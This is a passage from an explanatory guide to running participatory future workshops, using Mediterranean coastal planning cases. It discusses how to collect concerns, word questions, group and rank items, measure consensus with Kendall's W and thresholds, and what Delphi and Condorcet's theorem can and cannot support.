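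After seeing the full list, the students replaced two to four of their five original choices. One had started with images about the environment, business, culture and social life, and replaced four of them, mostly with environmental ones. Another moved from a focus on culture and the local economy to a wider mix. In the second round, the students dropped one or two of their new choices and moved partway back towards their first lists. Borri and colleagues see this as an oscillation in which people come closer together and then move apart.

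The replacements show that people will adopt ideas from others when they see them without names attached, but they are weak evidence that anyone's view of the region had changed. A student who picked five images at random from the 25 would, on average, keep one of his or her own and replace four. These students kept between one and three, so they favoured their own images a little more than chance would predict. Some may also have swapped an image for a better-worded version of the same thought. There was no control group that reconsidered its choices without seeing anything new, so it is unclear how much the students' choices would have shifted anyway.

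The students proposed policies only for the top-scoring image, because covering every image could have produced an unmanageable amount of material and the researchers did not need them all to see how people's choices changed. That image described preserving the natural landscape, both as a resource to live from and as a picture of one's homeland. Each student proposed three policies, and ten of the fifteen survived the two rounds of scoring. The choices moved from protecting green areas towards supporting local economies and teaching people about the environment. No policy won full agreement, although two images had. The researchers could not tell whether this was because thinking about real measures had made the students consider their interests more carefully or because the list was shorter.

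The students said afterwards that the images with the most votes often did not entirely represent what the group believed, which is probably the most useful finding for an organiser. Borri and colleagues had chosen numerical marks because averages are quick to calculate and easy to understand, but they acknowledge that forcing numbers onto such ideas led to misinterpretation. A facilitator can guard against this by reading out the top items and asking whether anything important is missing before the group moves on.

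The second session had 16 environmental engineering students working in pairs at eight computers. The pairs talked so much about what to enter that the session ran into a second day. Their images were longer and covered several subjects at once, which made them harder to compare. After seeing the full list, two pairs replaced all their choices but introduced no new subjects. Borri and colleagues conclude that better arguments had probably influenced the pairs more than new topics had. New subjects appeared only in the last round, and only faintly. The researchers suggest that the conversation within each pair had partly replaced the first exchange. That is plausible, though this session also had different students and a larger group than the first. Pairing people at a keyboard looks attractive for a workshop where participants are nervous about typing, so long as the organisers allow extra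 time and avoid pairing people of unequal status, such as a cleaner and a hotel owner.

Borri and colleagues also tried a different kind of software, in sessions with 5 and then 14 students. The students drew cognitive maps, which are diagrams of short statements joined by lines. A map of the bay might link "lively in winter" to "young families", then to "affordable flats" and "charge on second homes". Each student drew a map alone, then read all the others and could change their own. The students did not vote, because the researchers wanted the maps to become richer and did not want the group to converge.

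Many students added branches after reading. Some made an existing argument more specific, and others took up concerns that were new to them. Most additions could be traced to someone else's map, but the students often combined fragments from several maps into a clearer argument of their own. This is better evidence of learning than the replaced votes, because students can choose an item from a list without understanding it.

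Borri and colleagues found the futures in the maps more coherent than those from MeetingWorks, which seemed fragmented. However, the maps' brief statements contained less argument, so a reader could more easily misunderstand them. MeetingWorks made it easier to take issues apart and rearrange them, but it also led to repetition and contradictions. The researchers recommend combining the two approaches. For instance, a group could list its concerns item by item and later use maps to connect a vision with its obstacles and actions.

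These findings come from a few dozen students at most, who shared an education and had no stake in the outcome. The maps depended on the students' training in computing and graphics, which most residents of a coastal town lack. The paper describes its participants as two classes, so some students may have done both exercises and carried practice from one to the other. The researchers stated that the experiments had a narrow purpose and did not present them as complete scenario workshops. The experiments are best used as a source of ideas for running a session, to be tried on a small group first.

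### Online workshops and language models

Software can also include people who are not at the meeting. The Izmir workshop had no input from the many foreigners who owned second homes on the coast, although their houses were part of the problem under discussion. A meeting in the town would rarely reach these owners, and Borri and colleagues suggested adding them through the web.

Future workshops nevertheless remained face-to-face events until the coronavirus pandemic, according to a preface to *Digital Future Workshops* (Weh, Kinne and Popp, 2025). The book describes an online version that began in spring 2020 as part of a course for students working on sustainability at their universities. In another preface, Hans Holzinger of the Jungk library in Salzburg maintains that meeting in person will remain the ideal, because the sense of community gives people the energy to pursue their ideas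 afterwards. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured result, but the Izmir session gives it some support. Participants who struggled there could get help from a technician beside them or ask a neighbour, whereas someone alone at home has no such help and may leave.

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues designed and tested a workshop method that uses generative AI, the newest option, to give participants a larger part in creating scenarios. They think people need to participate to feel that the results are theirs. By that standard, even a well-written scenario from a language model is a poor result if participants cannot find their own contributions in it.

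Sorting is an obvious task to hand over, since a language model can group 85 statements in seconds. The risk is that participants will again be unable to see how the result was produced. "Sewage reaches the beach every August" and "we had to close the shellfish beds again" both fit under "water quality", but a summary with only that heading omits the threat to the fisherman's livelihood. Concerns that only one person raised are especially easy to lose this way. Organisers can reduce the risk by numbering the statements and requiring the model to list the numbers of all the statements under each heading. They can then check that every number appears, and participants can object if their item is in the wrong place. Organisers can also test the model beforehand on a list from an earlier workshop that includes a few unusual concerns, to see whether those concerns are still recognisable in the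 result.

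## Collecting concerns about the present

The facilitator opens the critique stage by reading out one question about the present. Everyone answers in writing, putting one short statement on each card or line of the screen. In Rabat, Borri and Camarda asked participants about their concerns over globalisation and changes in the city and its economy.

Participants don't debate the statements while they are still writing them. Aalborg University's *Future Workshop*, a Danish guide for teachers, forbids participants to dispute what others have said and lets them explain their own points afterwards. If the hotel owner could answer the cleaner's first card at once, she would probably make her second one milder. A drawback is that facilitators sometimes have to cut off a stimulating debate to keep to the phases, as Bayer (2026) notes in *Transformatives Lernen durch die Methode „Zukunftswerkstatt“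 nach Robert Jungk*, drawing on workshops she has run.

Participants also look back at the past. In Rabat, Borri and Camarda asked them for the major structural changes in the area over the previous twenty years, as well as its present problems. A structural change is a lasting one, such as the closing of a fishing harbour. Puglisi describes a related method called back-view mirror analysis, which is based on the idea that people find the future hard to think about, partly from fear and partly from lack of practice, and that the past is an easier place to start. A study in Västerås, Sweden, used it to trace an organisation's goals, resources, staff, structure, technology and surroundings. The researchers plot the trends, pick out the sudden breaks, and then hold a workshop on how the organisation coped with them.

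A group from the bay could do a small version of this in half an hour. Someone who remembers the town before the second homes has seen how much it can change in twenty years, which is useful before a session about the next thirty. Younger people and newcomers need something else to draw on, perhaps old photographs, or the older participants will dominate this part of the discussion.

### Wording the question

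HIIG's *Criticise your utopia*, a teaching exercise from an internet research institute in Berlin, asks people to say as specifically as they can what bothers, frightens or angers them, and why. Aalborg asks what constrains a person's options. PH Kärnten's *Unterrichtsmethode Zukunftswerkstatt*, from an Austrian teacher training college, suggests collecting reasons why things cannot go on as before. For MED 2050, a study of possible futures for the Mediterranean, the regional agricultural training organisation CIHEAM asked its students to name the major problems and opportunities they saw up to 2030 and 2050.

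These wordings would bring in different material. The table adapts them to the bay and adds one more bad example.

| Question | Likely result |
|---|---|
| What bothers, worries or angers you about life around the bay, and why? | Concerns from experience, with some reasons |
| What keeps you from living here as you would like? | Concrete limits on people's own lives, but little about wildlife or absent neighbours |
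| Why can't the bay go on like this? | Strong complaints from the unhappy and nothing from anyone who thinks it can |
| What problems and opportunities do you see up to 2050? | Forecasts mixed with complaints, and hopes that belong in the next stage |
| How can we reduce the damage from tourism? | Solutions to a problem the organisers have already chosen |

The first question is the best default. The CIHEAM question suits a survey of the whole region, but in a workshop it would make it harder to keep the present separate from the future, and the later stages depend on that separation.

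Even a good question draws different kinds of statements. "Sewage reaches the beach every August" describes a symptom, "The treatment plant is too small" gives a cause, and "We have no second treatment plant" is a missing solution phrased as a complaint. All three may come from the same smell on the beach. The symptom is the most useful here because other people can confirm it and it leaves the remedy open. The cause may be wrong, since the sewage could come from a broken pipe or down the river. The missing solution assumes a remedy before anyone has described a future.

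Facilitators shouldn't reject the other two. A guide on North Rhine-Westphalia's school development website counts poor solutions and missing resources as proper criticism. Someone who is told that their complaint is the wrong sort may also not write another. After the collection, the facilitator can ask the author of the third card what a second plant would change, and write the answer on a new card. The original card is worth keeping because a cause written down now often reappears as an obstacle in the third stage, and a missing solution as an action in the fourth.

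### When discontent is absent, hidden or divided

The critique stage depends on Ziegler's hypothesis that broad discontent creates a desire for change. Borri and Camarda expect that the contrast between what people dislike and what they want will drive them towards significant visions. For this to happen, people have to be unhappy, enough of them about related things, and their unhappiness has to turn into a wish for something else. A workshop can fail to meet any of these conditions, and the cards usually show which one was missing.

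People who are content write little, or write about minor matters and other people's troubles. If the facilitator presses them for more, they will complain only to satisfy the request. Asking what they would hate to lose works better. An owner who loves the bay as it is may answer "the empty cove beyond the lighthouse", which is also a concern about the present and can lead to a vision of protection.

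Participants who know little about a topic may raise few concerns about it, which can look like contentment. In 2023 and 2024 Bayer ran workshops in which school classes considered how to make their schools more sustainable. The pupils knew daily school life well, but they needed some basic knowledge of climate protection before they could spot problems. They had attended a session on the climate crisis about a week earlier but had forgotten much of it, so Bayer began by going back over their open questions. She advises against a lecture at that point because it can influence which concerns participants raise.

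According to Bayer, people who expect consequences for speaking openly offer only superficial criticism, which does little to motivate them. Her pupils at first joked about their school and became serious only after the teacher in the room encouraged them to speak. Anonymous cards help, but the pupils also needed a sign from the person with power over them that they could speak openly. In a planning workshop, the mayor might say at the start that criticism of the council is welcome. If nobody would believe the mayor, the mayor should stay away from this stage.

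This stage was also difficult in Tunis, where Camarda and Giordano report widespread scepticism about whether participatory scenarios could achieve anything. The scepticism especially slowed the first stages, which affected all the later ones. The officials taking part may also have had their own reasons for not listing what was wrong, though Camarda and Giordano mention only the scepticism.

Some people have many complaints but no longer expect anything to change. Bayer saw this in a workshop on climate education for working teachers, where years of bad experiences with bureaucracy weighed on the whole process. This case is the hardest to reconcile with Ziegler's hypothesis, because the discontent was real and broad but produced little desire for change. A facilitator who sees many cards about the same immovable authority could stop collecting early and move on to the visions, since more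 complaints would probably make participants more resigned.

Stakeholders may also disagree about what is wrong. *Interactive Problem Structuring with ICZM Stakeholders*, a paper on coastal management, states that they usually lack consensus on how a problem fits together. It reports on two coastal workshops that tried a simple computer tool for mapping causes and effects. Evaluations found that the tool made participants more aware of causal links and that people without technical training could use it fairly easily. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (2001) describes workshops that start from a commonly recognised problem, which avoids much of the disagreement. That requirement suits a town that agrees its centre is in decline, but it would exclude a bay where one participant writes "too many hotels" and another "not enough hotel beds".

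A workshop meant to end with alternatives can keep both cards, because they may lead to two different scenarios. Forcing agreement at this stage would remove one of those scenarios before anyone had described it.

Even an apparent agreement may depend on who takes part. Borri and colleagues describe a group in Rabat that had based its shared visions mainly on the economic opportunities and limits of the Maghreb, the region of north-west Africa that includes Morocco. After an institutional leader joined, the group redefined its visions in religious and social terms. Borri and colleagues treat such newcomers as enriching a group, because they bring knowledge it lacked. But to an observer, a group deferring to a senior person would look much the same. Either way, the earlier visions had rested on an incomplete account of what mattered to people, and a more mixed group at the critique stage might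 have noticed this sooner.

### Headings chosen before or after

Once collected, the statements have to be grouped. In Izmir, the facilitators of the computer session chose five headings beforehand: political and institutional, physical and environmental, social and cultural, economic, and "others". Borri and Camarda explain this as a compromise. The software could not simplify the list well, and they feared that letting participants define the issue areas freely would produce too many combinations to handle.

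The compromise did not save much effort. Participants had to place issues under the headings one at a time, in many small steps, and they became disoriented and lost interest. Many answers were redundant or inconsistent, which Borri and Camarda think was probably because participants lost concentration. The program was partly responsible, since people can sort much faster with cards on a wall.

Fixed headings can also separate related concerns, a problem that better software would not fix. Suppose one card says that a fisherman sold his boat and nobody took over the mooring, another that the primary school has lost a class, and a third that most of the windows on the harbour are dark in January. Under the Izmir headings, the first would go under "economy" and the second under "society", while the third might go anywhere. Side by side on a wall, the three cards describe a town that empties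 in winter. "A town that empties in winter" is a better heading than "economy" because it identifies a problem, and people can later imagine the town without that problem.

In future workshops, such headings usually emerge from the participants' statements. In Participedia's *Future Workshop* (2017), participants write cards and then cluster them on a board. In Rabat, staff did the grouping, but they also worked from the statements. They tried strictly to protect the variety of ideas and reduced the 63 items only to 40. Borri and Camarda admit that this method does not avoid bias and that an outsider's summary may differ substantially from what people meant. They still preferred it to a group discussion because it took less time and would also work for remote sessions.

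So headings drawn from the statements can still reflect how the staff, rather than the participants, would group the concerns. If the staff must do the grouping, they can pin up the result with every original card visible and give participants ten minutes to move their own cards.

Fixed headings make it easier to compare groups and to spot gaps, such as when a group of officials fills a wall with cards about pollution and housing but writes nothing about politics. The organisers can get both benefits by letting the group make its own headings first and then reading out the five Izmir headings as a checklist. If a heading has no cards, the facilitator asks whether the group really has nothing to say about it.

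### Whether complaints produce only their opposites

The most serious objection to collecting concerns first is that it may narrow the visions that follow. People who have spent an hour discussing sewage may imagine a bay without sewage and stop there. The instructions encourage this. Participedia's entry tells participants to turn the critique points into their opposites as starting points for the fantasy phase, and Aalborg's guide describes that phase as turning the critique "on its head". The youth group in Salzburg worked this way.

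Turning a complaint into its opposite also keeps the complaint's assumptions. "Too few parking spaces" becomes "enough parking spaces", for example, and nobody asks why everyone comes by car. Slaughter (1991) ranks problem-focused work near the bottom of his levels of futures studies because it looks for solutions at a superficial level and takes existing arrangements for granted. He ranks work that compares the assumptions behind different views higher.

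Appreciative inquiry is the best-known alternative. David Cooperrider and Suresh Srivastva developed it at Case Western Reserve University in the United States in the 1980s, as a way of changing organisations without treating them as problems to be solved. Participants typically interview each other about times when things were at their best, identify what made those times possible, and imagine a future in which such times are normal. In the bay, someone might describe the winter when the fishermen repaired the old slipway together and half the town came to help. That story could lead to a vision of shared work on the harbour, which a list of complaints probably wouldn't include.

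One reason to start with critique is that the work has to deal with problems the participants themselves consider important, so Aalborg's guide insists that they be critical before they are constructive. Bayer adds that this phase shows people that others are listening and lets them learn about each other's lives. Asking for good stories could easily silence the cleaner, because she missed her last bus most often during the hotel's best August on record. Jungk's interviews in Vienna are a reason to prepare people before asking them about the future, but appreciative inquiry also does this, with different material.

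There is little other evidence. Bayer writes that researchers have yet to study whether, and under what conditions, future workshops promote transformative learning, which changes how people see a problem. Nobody seems to have compared the two openings directly either, by randomly splitting one pool of stakeholders, starting one half with complaints and the other with successes, and asking outsiders to judge the visions without knowing which half produced them. Until someone does, the choice depends on facilitators' experience, and most of that experience comes from people who already use one of the two methods. Bayer's account does support the critics on one point. Jungk noticed in the anti-nuclear movement that people often got stuck in criticism, so he turned to creativity techniques.

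Many organisers mix the two openings. HIIG's exercise puts a column for opportunities and welcome developments beside the column for complaints. A guide from North Rhine-Westphalia's public health centre allows participants to mention what is going well during the critique phase. The visioning procedure that Puglisi outlines covers present problems first, then past successes, then wishes. This order seems sensible for a bay with both angry and contented residents, because people can complain before anyone asks them to be positive, and the fantasy phase has more than complaints to work with.

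Sohail Inayatullah's causal layered analysis, which Puglisi also describes, deals with Slaughter's objection more directly. It examines an issue at four depths and is best used before a group builds scenarios. For the sewage, the surface layer is the August headlines. The second layer is the social causes, such as a council that depends on income from building permits. The third is the worldview that makes those causes seem normal, perhaps a belief that more visitors always mean a richer town. The deepest is a myth or image, perhaps that the sea washes everything clean. A group doesn't have time to analyze forty concerns this way, but analyzing the two or three it cares about most would give people more to imagine than a bigger sewage plant.

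As soon as the first visions are on the wall, the organisers can check whether the concerns have narrowed them by seeing if each vision reverses a concern. If they all do, the facilitator can ask what people would want from the bay once all the complaints had been dealt with.

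## Cutting a long list to a short one

Most groups cannot work through forty concerns in the later stages, because each can lead to several visions, obstacles and actions. The organisers therefore shorten the list, and whoever cuts it decides which problems the scenarios will address. Borri and Camarda give figures for this work in Rabat and report the steps that failed.

### The Rabat list, step by step

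| Step | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eleven participants typed their concerns | 63 statements |
| 2 | Staff merged similar statements | 40 concerns |
| 3 | Participants rated each concern from 0 to 5 | Three quarters scored between 3 and 4.5 |
| 4 | Each participant chose the ten most important concerns and ranked them | Only 5 of the 40 dropped out |
| 5 | Staff kept the concerns with the best average ranks | 17 concerns |
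| 6 | Participants discussed the list in the program's chat | No real gain in agreement |
| 7 | Participants chose and ranked again | Still no agreement, so all 17 went forward |

Borri and Camarda put the reduction in step 2 at 30%, but going from 63 statements to 40 concerns is a cut of 37%. Even that is small. Combining at least two statements in every concern would have required at least 80 statements, so at least 17 of the 40 concerns must have come from a single statement. Either the eleven participants had quite different worries or the staff merged too cautiously. The organisers could have found out which by asking the participants to merge any concerns they thought were the same.

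The ratings in step 3 put about thirty concerns within a point and a half of each other. This is common, since people can give high marks to as many concerns as they like, and they were rating things they had thought worth writing down. Neighbouring concerns in that band were about 0.05 points apart on average. With eleven raters, one person raising one mark by a point would raise a concern's average by 0.09, enough to move it up nearly two places. The organisers could conclude that participants took most of the list seriously, but they could learn very little from the order within the band.

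Choosing ten is stricter because every choice uses up a place. If all eleven people had agreed, they would have picked the same ten concerns and left the other thirty without votes. If they had picked at random, about two concerns would have had no votes. Assuming the five concerns that dropped out were the ones nobody chose, the choices in Rabat were much closer to random than to full agreement.

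Even so, the group may have shared a few priorities. If everyone had chosen the same four concerns and picked their other six at random, about five concerns would also have had no votes. A count of how many people chose each concern would have shown whether it did. Step 4 keeps a concern that appears on one list as well as one that appears on eleven, but only the second is a priority of the whole group.

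Borri and Camarda point out that writers on Delphi do not expect convergence this early, and the usual response is another round. To save time, the staff made the cut to 17 themselves, without showing the participants how they did it. If the same assumption about the five holds, each of the 18 concerns they removed had been among at least one person's ten most important. Borri and Camarda call the cut risky and excuse it only because the project was experimental. They write that such a cut should normally remove just a few concerns that people agree are minor.

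The organisers could have tested how much the shortlist depended on who attended by leaving out one participant's ranking at a time and recalculating. The list is fairly stable if the same 17 concerns come out nearly every time, but not if several change whenever one person is left out.

Participants used the chat enthusiastically, and it gave fluent speakers no advantage, though it presumably favoured fast typists. It did not bring participants closer together. Borri and Camarda conclude that when disagreement is high, a group probably has to repeat the cycle repeatedly. But participants may also have understood each other and still wanted different things. The chat log could have helped show whether they were arguing about facts, the meaning of an item or what they wanted. More discussion is likely to help with the first two.

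After the repeated ranking also failed, the organisers stopped ranking and took all 17 remaining concerns forward. That was sensible, but a group that cannot agree on which concerns to keep has not agreed on which to drop either, and the organisers did not restore the 23 they had already cut.

The organisers had planned to record how each person's ratings changed from round to round and to ask people how much they had learned, but technical problems and lack of time prevented both. They had a vague early impression that the group began with financial and economic criteria and moved towards social and environmental ones. If they are right, cutting the list early is especially risky, because a social concern that ranked low in the first round might have risen in the third.

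### What an average hides

The cut in Rabat relied on averages, which can mislead even when everyone has rated every item. Suppose five people around the bay rate three concerns.

| Concern | Ratings | Average | Median | People giving 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last bus leaves before the hotel shift ends | 5, 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2.8 | 4 | 3 |
| The signs on the promenade have faded | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |
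| The shellfish beds keep closing | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |

If the organisers keep every concern with an average score of at least 3, they will keep the faded signs and drop the bus. Nobody cares much about the signs, but the bus may be the most serious concern of three people in five, and the two who gave it a zero have cars.

Using the median, or middle rating, keeps the bus on the short list but not the shellfish beds, although two people gave the beds the highest mark. Any single figure will lose information like this. With a few dozen concerns, organisers can print all the marks beside each one, which makes a split like 5, 5, 4, 0, 0 obvious.

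A zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the problem does not exist, that it does not affect the person rating it, or that the person knows nothing about it. A separate "don't know" box keeps answers of the last kind out of the average.

Rankings stop people from giving everything a 4, but they hide how strongly people feel, since someone's first and second choices may be almost equal or far apart. When each person ranks only ten items out of forty, the staff have to decide how to treat the blanks. If they average only the ranks people gave, a concern that only one person ranked, in first place, beats one that all eleven ranked second. If they count a blank as last place, a concern that matters intensely to two people has almost no chance. The first rule suits a search for unusual concerns, and the second suits a search for common ground. The organisers should choose between them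 before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the rule that produces the list they like.

When people rank options, the majority preferences can contradict one another, which matters more when a group chooses between whole scenarios. People may also feel that a list of their own top-scoring items does not represent them, as the student sessions in Bari showed.

### Measuring agreement

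When everyone has ranked the same items from first to last, organisers can measure agreement with Kendall's W, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that all the rankings are identical. The formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of people and n the number of items. To find S, add up the ranks for each item, take the difference between each sum and the average sum, square the differences and add the squares. Three people ranking three concerns might produce this:

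| Concern | First person | Second person | Third person | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Housing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Buses | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The average rank sum is 6, so the differences are −2, 0 and 2, and S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The numerator is 12 × 8 = 96 and the denominator is 9 × 24 = 216, which gives W = 0.44. If all three had given the same ranking, the sums would have been 3, 6 and 9, and S would have been 18, the largest value possible here. W is the group's S divided by that maximum, or 8/18.

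A value of 0.44 is weak for a group of three, though it may look like moderate agreement. The value expected by chance is 1 divided by the number of people, so three people ranking at random would average 0.33. For eleven people, as in Rabat, the chance value is only 0.09, and 0.44 would be much further above it.

W can also be the same for a divided group and a confused one. Suppose two people rank sewage first, housing second and buses third, and two others rank them in the reverse order. Each concern has a rank sum of 8, so W is 0, even though each pair agrees perfectly. An organiser who looked only at W would take this split for failure, although each camp could lead to its own scenario.

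The formula cannot be applied directly to the Rabat rankings because each person ranked only ten concerns. The organisers could have given the other thirty a shared rank of 25.5 and used a version of W that corrects for ties, or asked everyone to rank all 17 remaining concerns. People probably rank the top and bottom of a list that long more carefully than the middle.

Many Delphi studies use a simpler measure, the percentage of people who agree, with thresholds that vary a good deal. In *Targeted temperature control following traumatic brain injury*, a medical panel of 18 decided in advance that strong consensus required 16 members and moderate consensus 14, or 78%. The *7th SOSORT consensus paper*, on treating curvature of the spine, counts 75% to 89% as good consensus and even 51% as weak consensus. It openly justifies these bands by the generally low agreement on the topic, but lowering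 a threshold because people disagree makes it a poor test of agreement.

In a small group, one or two people can also decide whether an item reaches the threshold. With eleven participants, a threshold of 70% requires eight votes, 75% requires nine and 90% requires ten. If eight of the eleven are officials, a 70% rule lets them pass or reject any item even if the other three all disagree. *Preparing tomorrow's health entrepreneurs*, a study with 29 participants and a 70% threshold, therefore also compared the views of the different stakeholder groups wherever enough people had answered. In a mixed group of eleven, a role with two or three members is too small for percentages, but the facilitator can mark each role's votes in a different colour if those members accept less anonymity.

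Absences can also make agreement look higher than it is. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* describes a Delphi in which this happened when two people who disagreed with one of the statements missed the second round. On a panel of eleven, seven supporters make up 64%. If two opponents leave, the same seven make up 78%, and the statement passes a 70% threshold even though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should always report how many people answered.

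A last mistake is to treat stability as agreement. In *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?*, participants saw the average scores after each round and could revise their own. After the second round only one person changed any scores, and the study took this as a sign that the panel had reached consensus. But the five people at the bay could give the bus 5, 5, 4, 0 and 0 in every round, so their scores would be stable even though they disagreed.

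### Better judgement or conformity

Borri and Camarda wanted the short list to result from mutual learning. If the rankings in Rabat had converged, the organisers would still have needed to know whether participants had learned something or just given in.

Delphi has a fairly good record on questions with a correct answer. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert opinions in forecasting*, reviewed studies that compared it with ordinary meetings and found that Delphi groups were more accurate in five, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Compared with the average first answer of people who had not interacted, Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Only five of those twelve reported clear gains in accuracy, and the other seven gave partial support.

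These results do not show that convergence is a sign of accuracy. According to Rowe and Wright, opinions generally move closer together over the rounds whether or not they improve. In a 1971 experiment, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. Other researchers compared Delphi panels with people who answered the same questions again without seeing anyone else's answers. Seeing the group's average either made no difference or made the answers worse.

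Rowe and Wright's own 1996 experiment most clearly separates learning from conformity. Between rounds of forecasting, some people saw the average forecast, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other two groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. So seeing an average can change people's forecasts without making them more accurate, and a large shift between rounds does not prove that people have learned.

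Puglisi reports a related criticism, that Delphi produces a "strained consensus". In the classical procedure, only people whose answers are far from the average have to justify them, so they can avoid this by moving towards the middle. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone for reasons, mainly because people may give the same answer for different reasons. This would also remove the extra burden on dissenters.

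People can also give others' views too little weight. Bolger and Wright (2011) discuss this tendency in *Improving the Delphi process* and suggest making participants more involved and motivated. They too think that the best feedback is the panellists' detailed reasoning. In Rabat, the participants gave numbers first and could explain them only later, in the chat. A facilitator could instead ask each person for one written sentence on why their top three concerns matter, which would give the group 33 sentences to read before ranking again.

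Borri and Camarda acknowledge a common objection to this kind of planning, that an issue may win support because people argue for it well rather than because it is important. Rowe and Wright raise a similar concern that the most eloquent people may have too much influence when participants talk between rounds. Studies comparing spoken discussion with standard Delphi have mixed results. Unsigned written reasons conceal who wrote them, but they still favour people who write well.

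The makeup of the group also affects convergence. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) simulated a Delphi with software agents that influenced one another through networks. Whether the agents reached full or partial consensus depended appreciably on how willing they were to change, and Delphi seemed to build consensus better when the experts were fairly alike. Agents in such a simulation can agree without learning anything about transport. Rowe and Wright, who care about accuracy, recommend experts with different kinds of knowledge. An organiser who wants good judgement would therefore choose a more varied panel than one who wants easy agreement.

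Almost all the evidence on Delphi's accuracy comes from forecasts and general knowledge questions, often with students as the panel. Researchers can check those answers against a known result, such as a football score, which they can't do for a judgment that buses matter more than sewage. Delphi is therefore easier to defend for the factual parts of a list, such as how often the treatment plant overflows, than for choosing priorities.

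### What Condorcet's theorem can support

Borri and Camarda also cite the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, whose jury theorem gives a reason to trust majorities. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each person is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three people is then right about 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75%. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time.

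Borri and Camarda list three conditions: the chance of a correct decision depends on the voters' technical experience, the voters share a common aim, and they are statistically independent. The theorem favours the group only if that experience makes voters right more often than wrong.

Discussion makes people's votes no longer independent. If ten people copy the mayor, the majority is right exactly as often as the mayor, 60% of the time. If the eleven form blocs of four, four and three, and each bloc follows one member, the group is only as reliable as three people voting independently. Discussion may still be worthwhile, because people who share what they know may each be right more often, but that improvement comes from the information, not from the number of votes.

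The condition that participants share an aim is harder to meet with a list of concerns. "Does the August sewage come down the river?" has a correct answer that everyone at the bay would like to know. The answer to "Are there too few hotel beds?" may be yes for the hotel owner and no for a neighbour who wants quiet evenings, without either being mistaken, so a majority on that question shows which interest has more people in the room.

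Borri and Camarda recognise this difficulty and suggest replacing the correct choice with an "expected choice", the one that voters from an infinitely large population would make in a poll. The claim is then that the group's choice represents that population's, not that it is correct, so it depends on how the organisers selected the participants. The eleven participants in Rabat were not a random sample of any population, and even a random sample of eleven would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way.

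To apply the theorem, the facilitator can mark the cards that make a factual claim and settle those claims by measurement, by asking someone who knows, or by a secret vote before any discussion. Votes on the remaining cards record what people want.

### When the list will not shrink

Publishing the cuts is the easiest remedy for an undisclosed reduction like the one in Rabat. The organisers show the dropped concerns beside the ones they kept, with the number of people who chose each, and ask whether anything should come back. Software simplifies this. According to Camarda and Giordano, MeetingWorks could display the level of agreement on the main screen, and the organisers could add a step when a result was surprising. Khakee wants stakeholders to sort through arguments together, with an expert's help, and warns against a summary so abstract that they cannot identify with it. Publishing the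 cuts lets stakeholders check the summary for this problem. It works less well for people who are reluctant to defend a dropped concern in public, so the organisers should also accept written objections.

A minority list protects concerns that matter a great deal to a few people. If each of the eleven participants in Rabat could have restored one dropped concern, the list might have grown from 17 to 28, which is hardly a cut. If restoring a concern had taken two people, the list could have grown only to 22. But the hotel cleaner would then be unable to restore a concern about the bus if no other participant takes it. Where a stakeholder group has only one representative, that person should be able to restore a concern alone.

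A stopping rule prevents the organisers from repeating rounds until people give in, or from stopping as soon as the list looks right. Rowe and Wright recommend continuing until the answers are stable, and consider three structured rounds generally enough. They warn that more rounds make more people drop out, and that it is a mistake to press for consensus when panellists have basic reasons to disagree. For a group like Rabat's, a rule might allow at most three rounds and stop earlier if fewer than ten of the 110 choices change from one round to the next. The organisers then report how much agreement there is, even if there is little. Such decisions remain partly a matter of judgement, and *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to agreeing on what medical trials should measure, lists the number of rounds, the scoring and the type of feedback among the choices for which the best method is still uncertain.

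All three remedies are for groups that need a single list. A group can instead carry its disagreement forward into separate scenarios, as with the cards about too many hotels and too few hotel beds. Puglisi describes the policy Delphi, a version of Delphi designed to bring out opposing views and collect as many opinions as possible. She also notes that ordinary Delphi panels sometimes split between two answers, perhaps because the two sides rely on different data or interpret the same data differently.

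The organisers can find such a split by comparing people's top-ten lists in pairs. Two people who each choose ten concerns at random from forty will have 2.5 in common on average. If five participants share six or seven choices with one another and only one or two with everyone else, they probably form a camp. Each camp's concerns can then be the starting point for a separate scenario, and any concerns that both camps chose belong in both scenarios.

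This would have suited Rabat better than another round of ranking, provided the disagreement there had some pattern. If all eleven people had different worries, there were no camps to find, and the organisers would have done better to keep all forty concerns and group them under a few headings. Dividing people into camps may also lead them to defend a side they joined only by filling in a form. People who disagree about what is wrong with the bay may still want much the same future for it, so participants should be free to choose again which concerns they work from when they start on their visions.

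## Describing desired futures without present constraints

Once the concerns are on the wall, the facilitator asks the participants to ignore today's practical limits and describe the future they want. For the bay, the instruction might be: "It is ten in the morning on a Tuesday in February, thirty years from now. Money, laws and the council did not stand in the way, and the bay is as you hoped. Where are you, and what is happening around you?"

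Asking participants to describe an ordinary winter weekday in the future discourages them from making it sound like a holiday brochure. It also helps to have them speak in the present tense, because they then have to describe life in the town rather than propose a measure to improve it, such as a second treatment plant. The facilitator doesn't ask how the town got there, because the next stages deal with that.

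In *Visioning and societal transformation*, Vervoort, van Haasbergen and Beaudoin (2025) warn that groups easily confuse what they want with what they think might happen. They wrote this Utrecht University guide for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. A participant at the bay who writes "fewer tourists, because the summers are too hot" has made a forecast. The facilitator can set the card aside for later and ask whether the writer would still want fewer tourists if the summers stayed as they are.

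### Ways in

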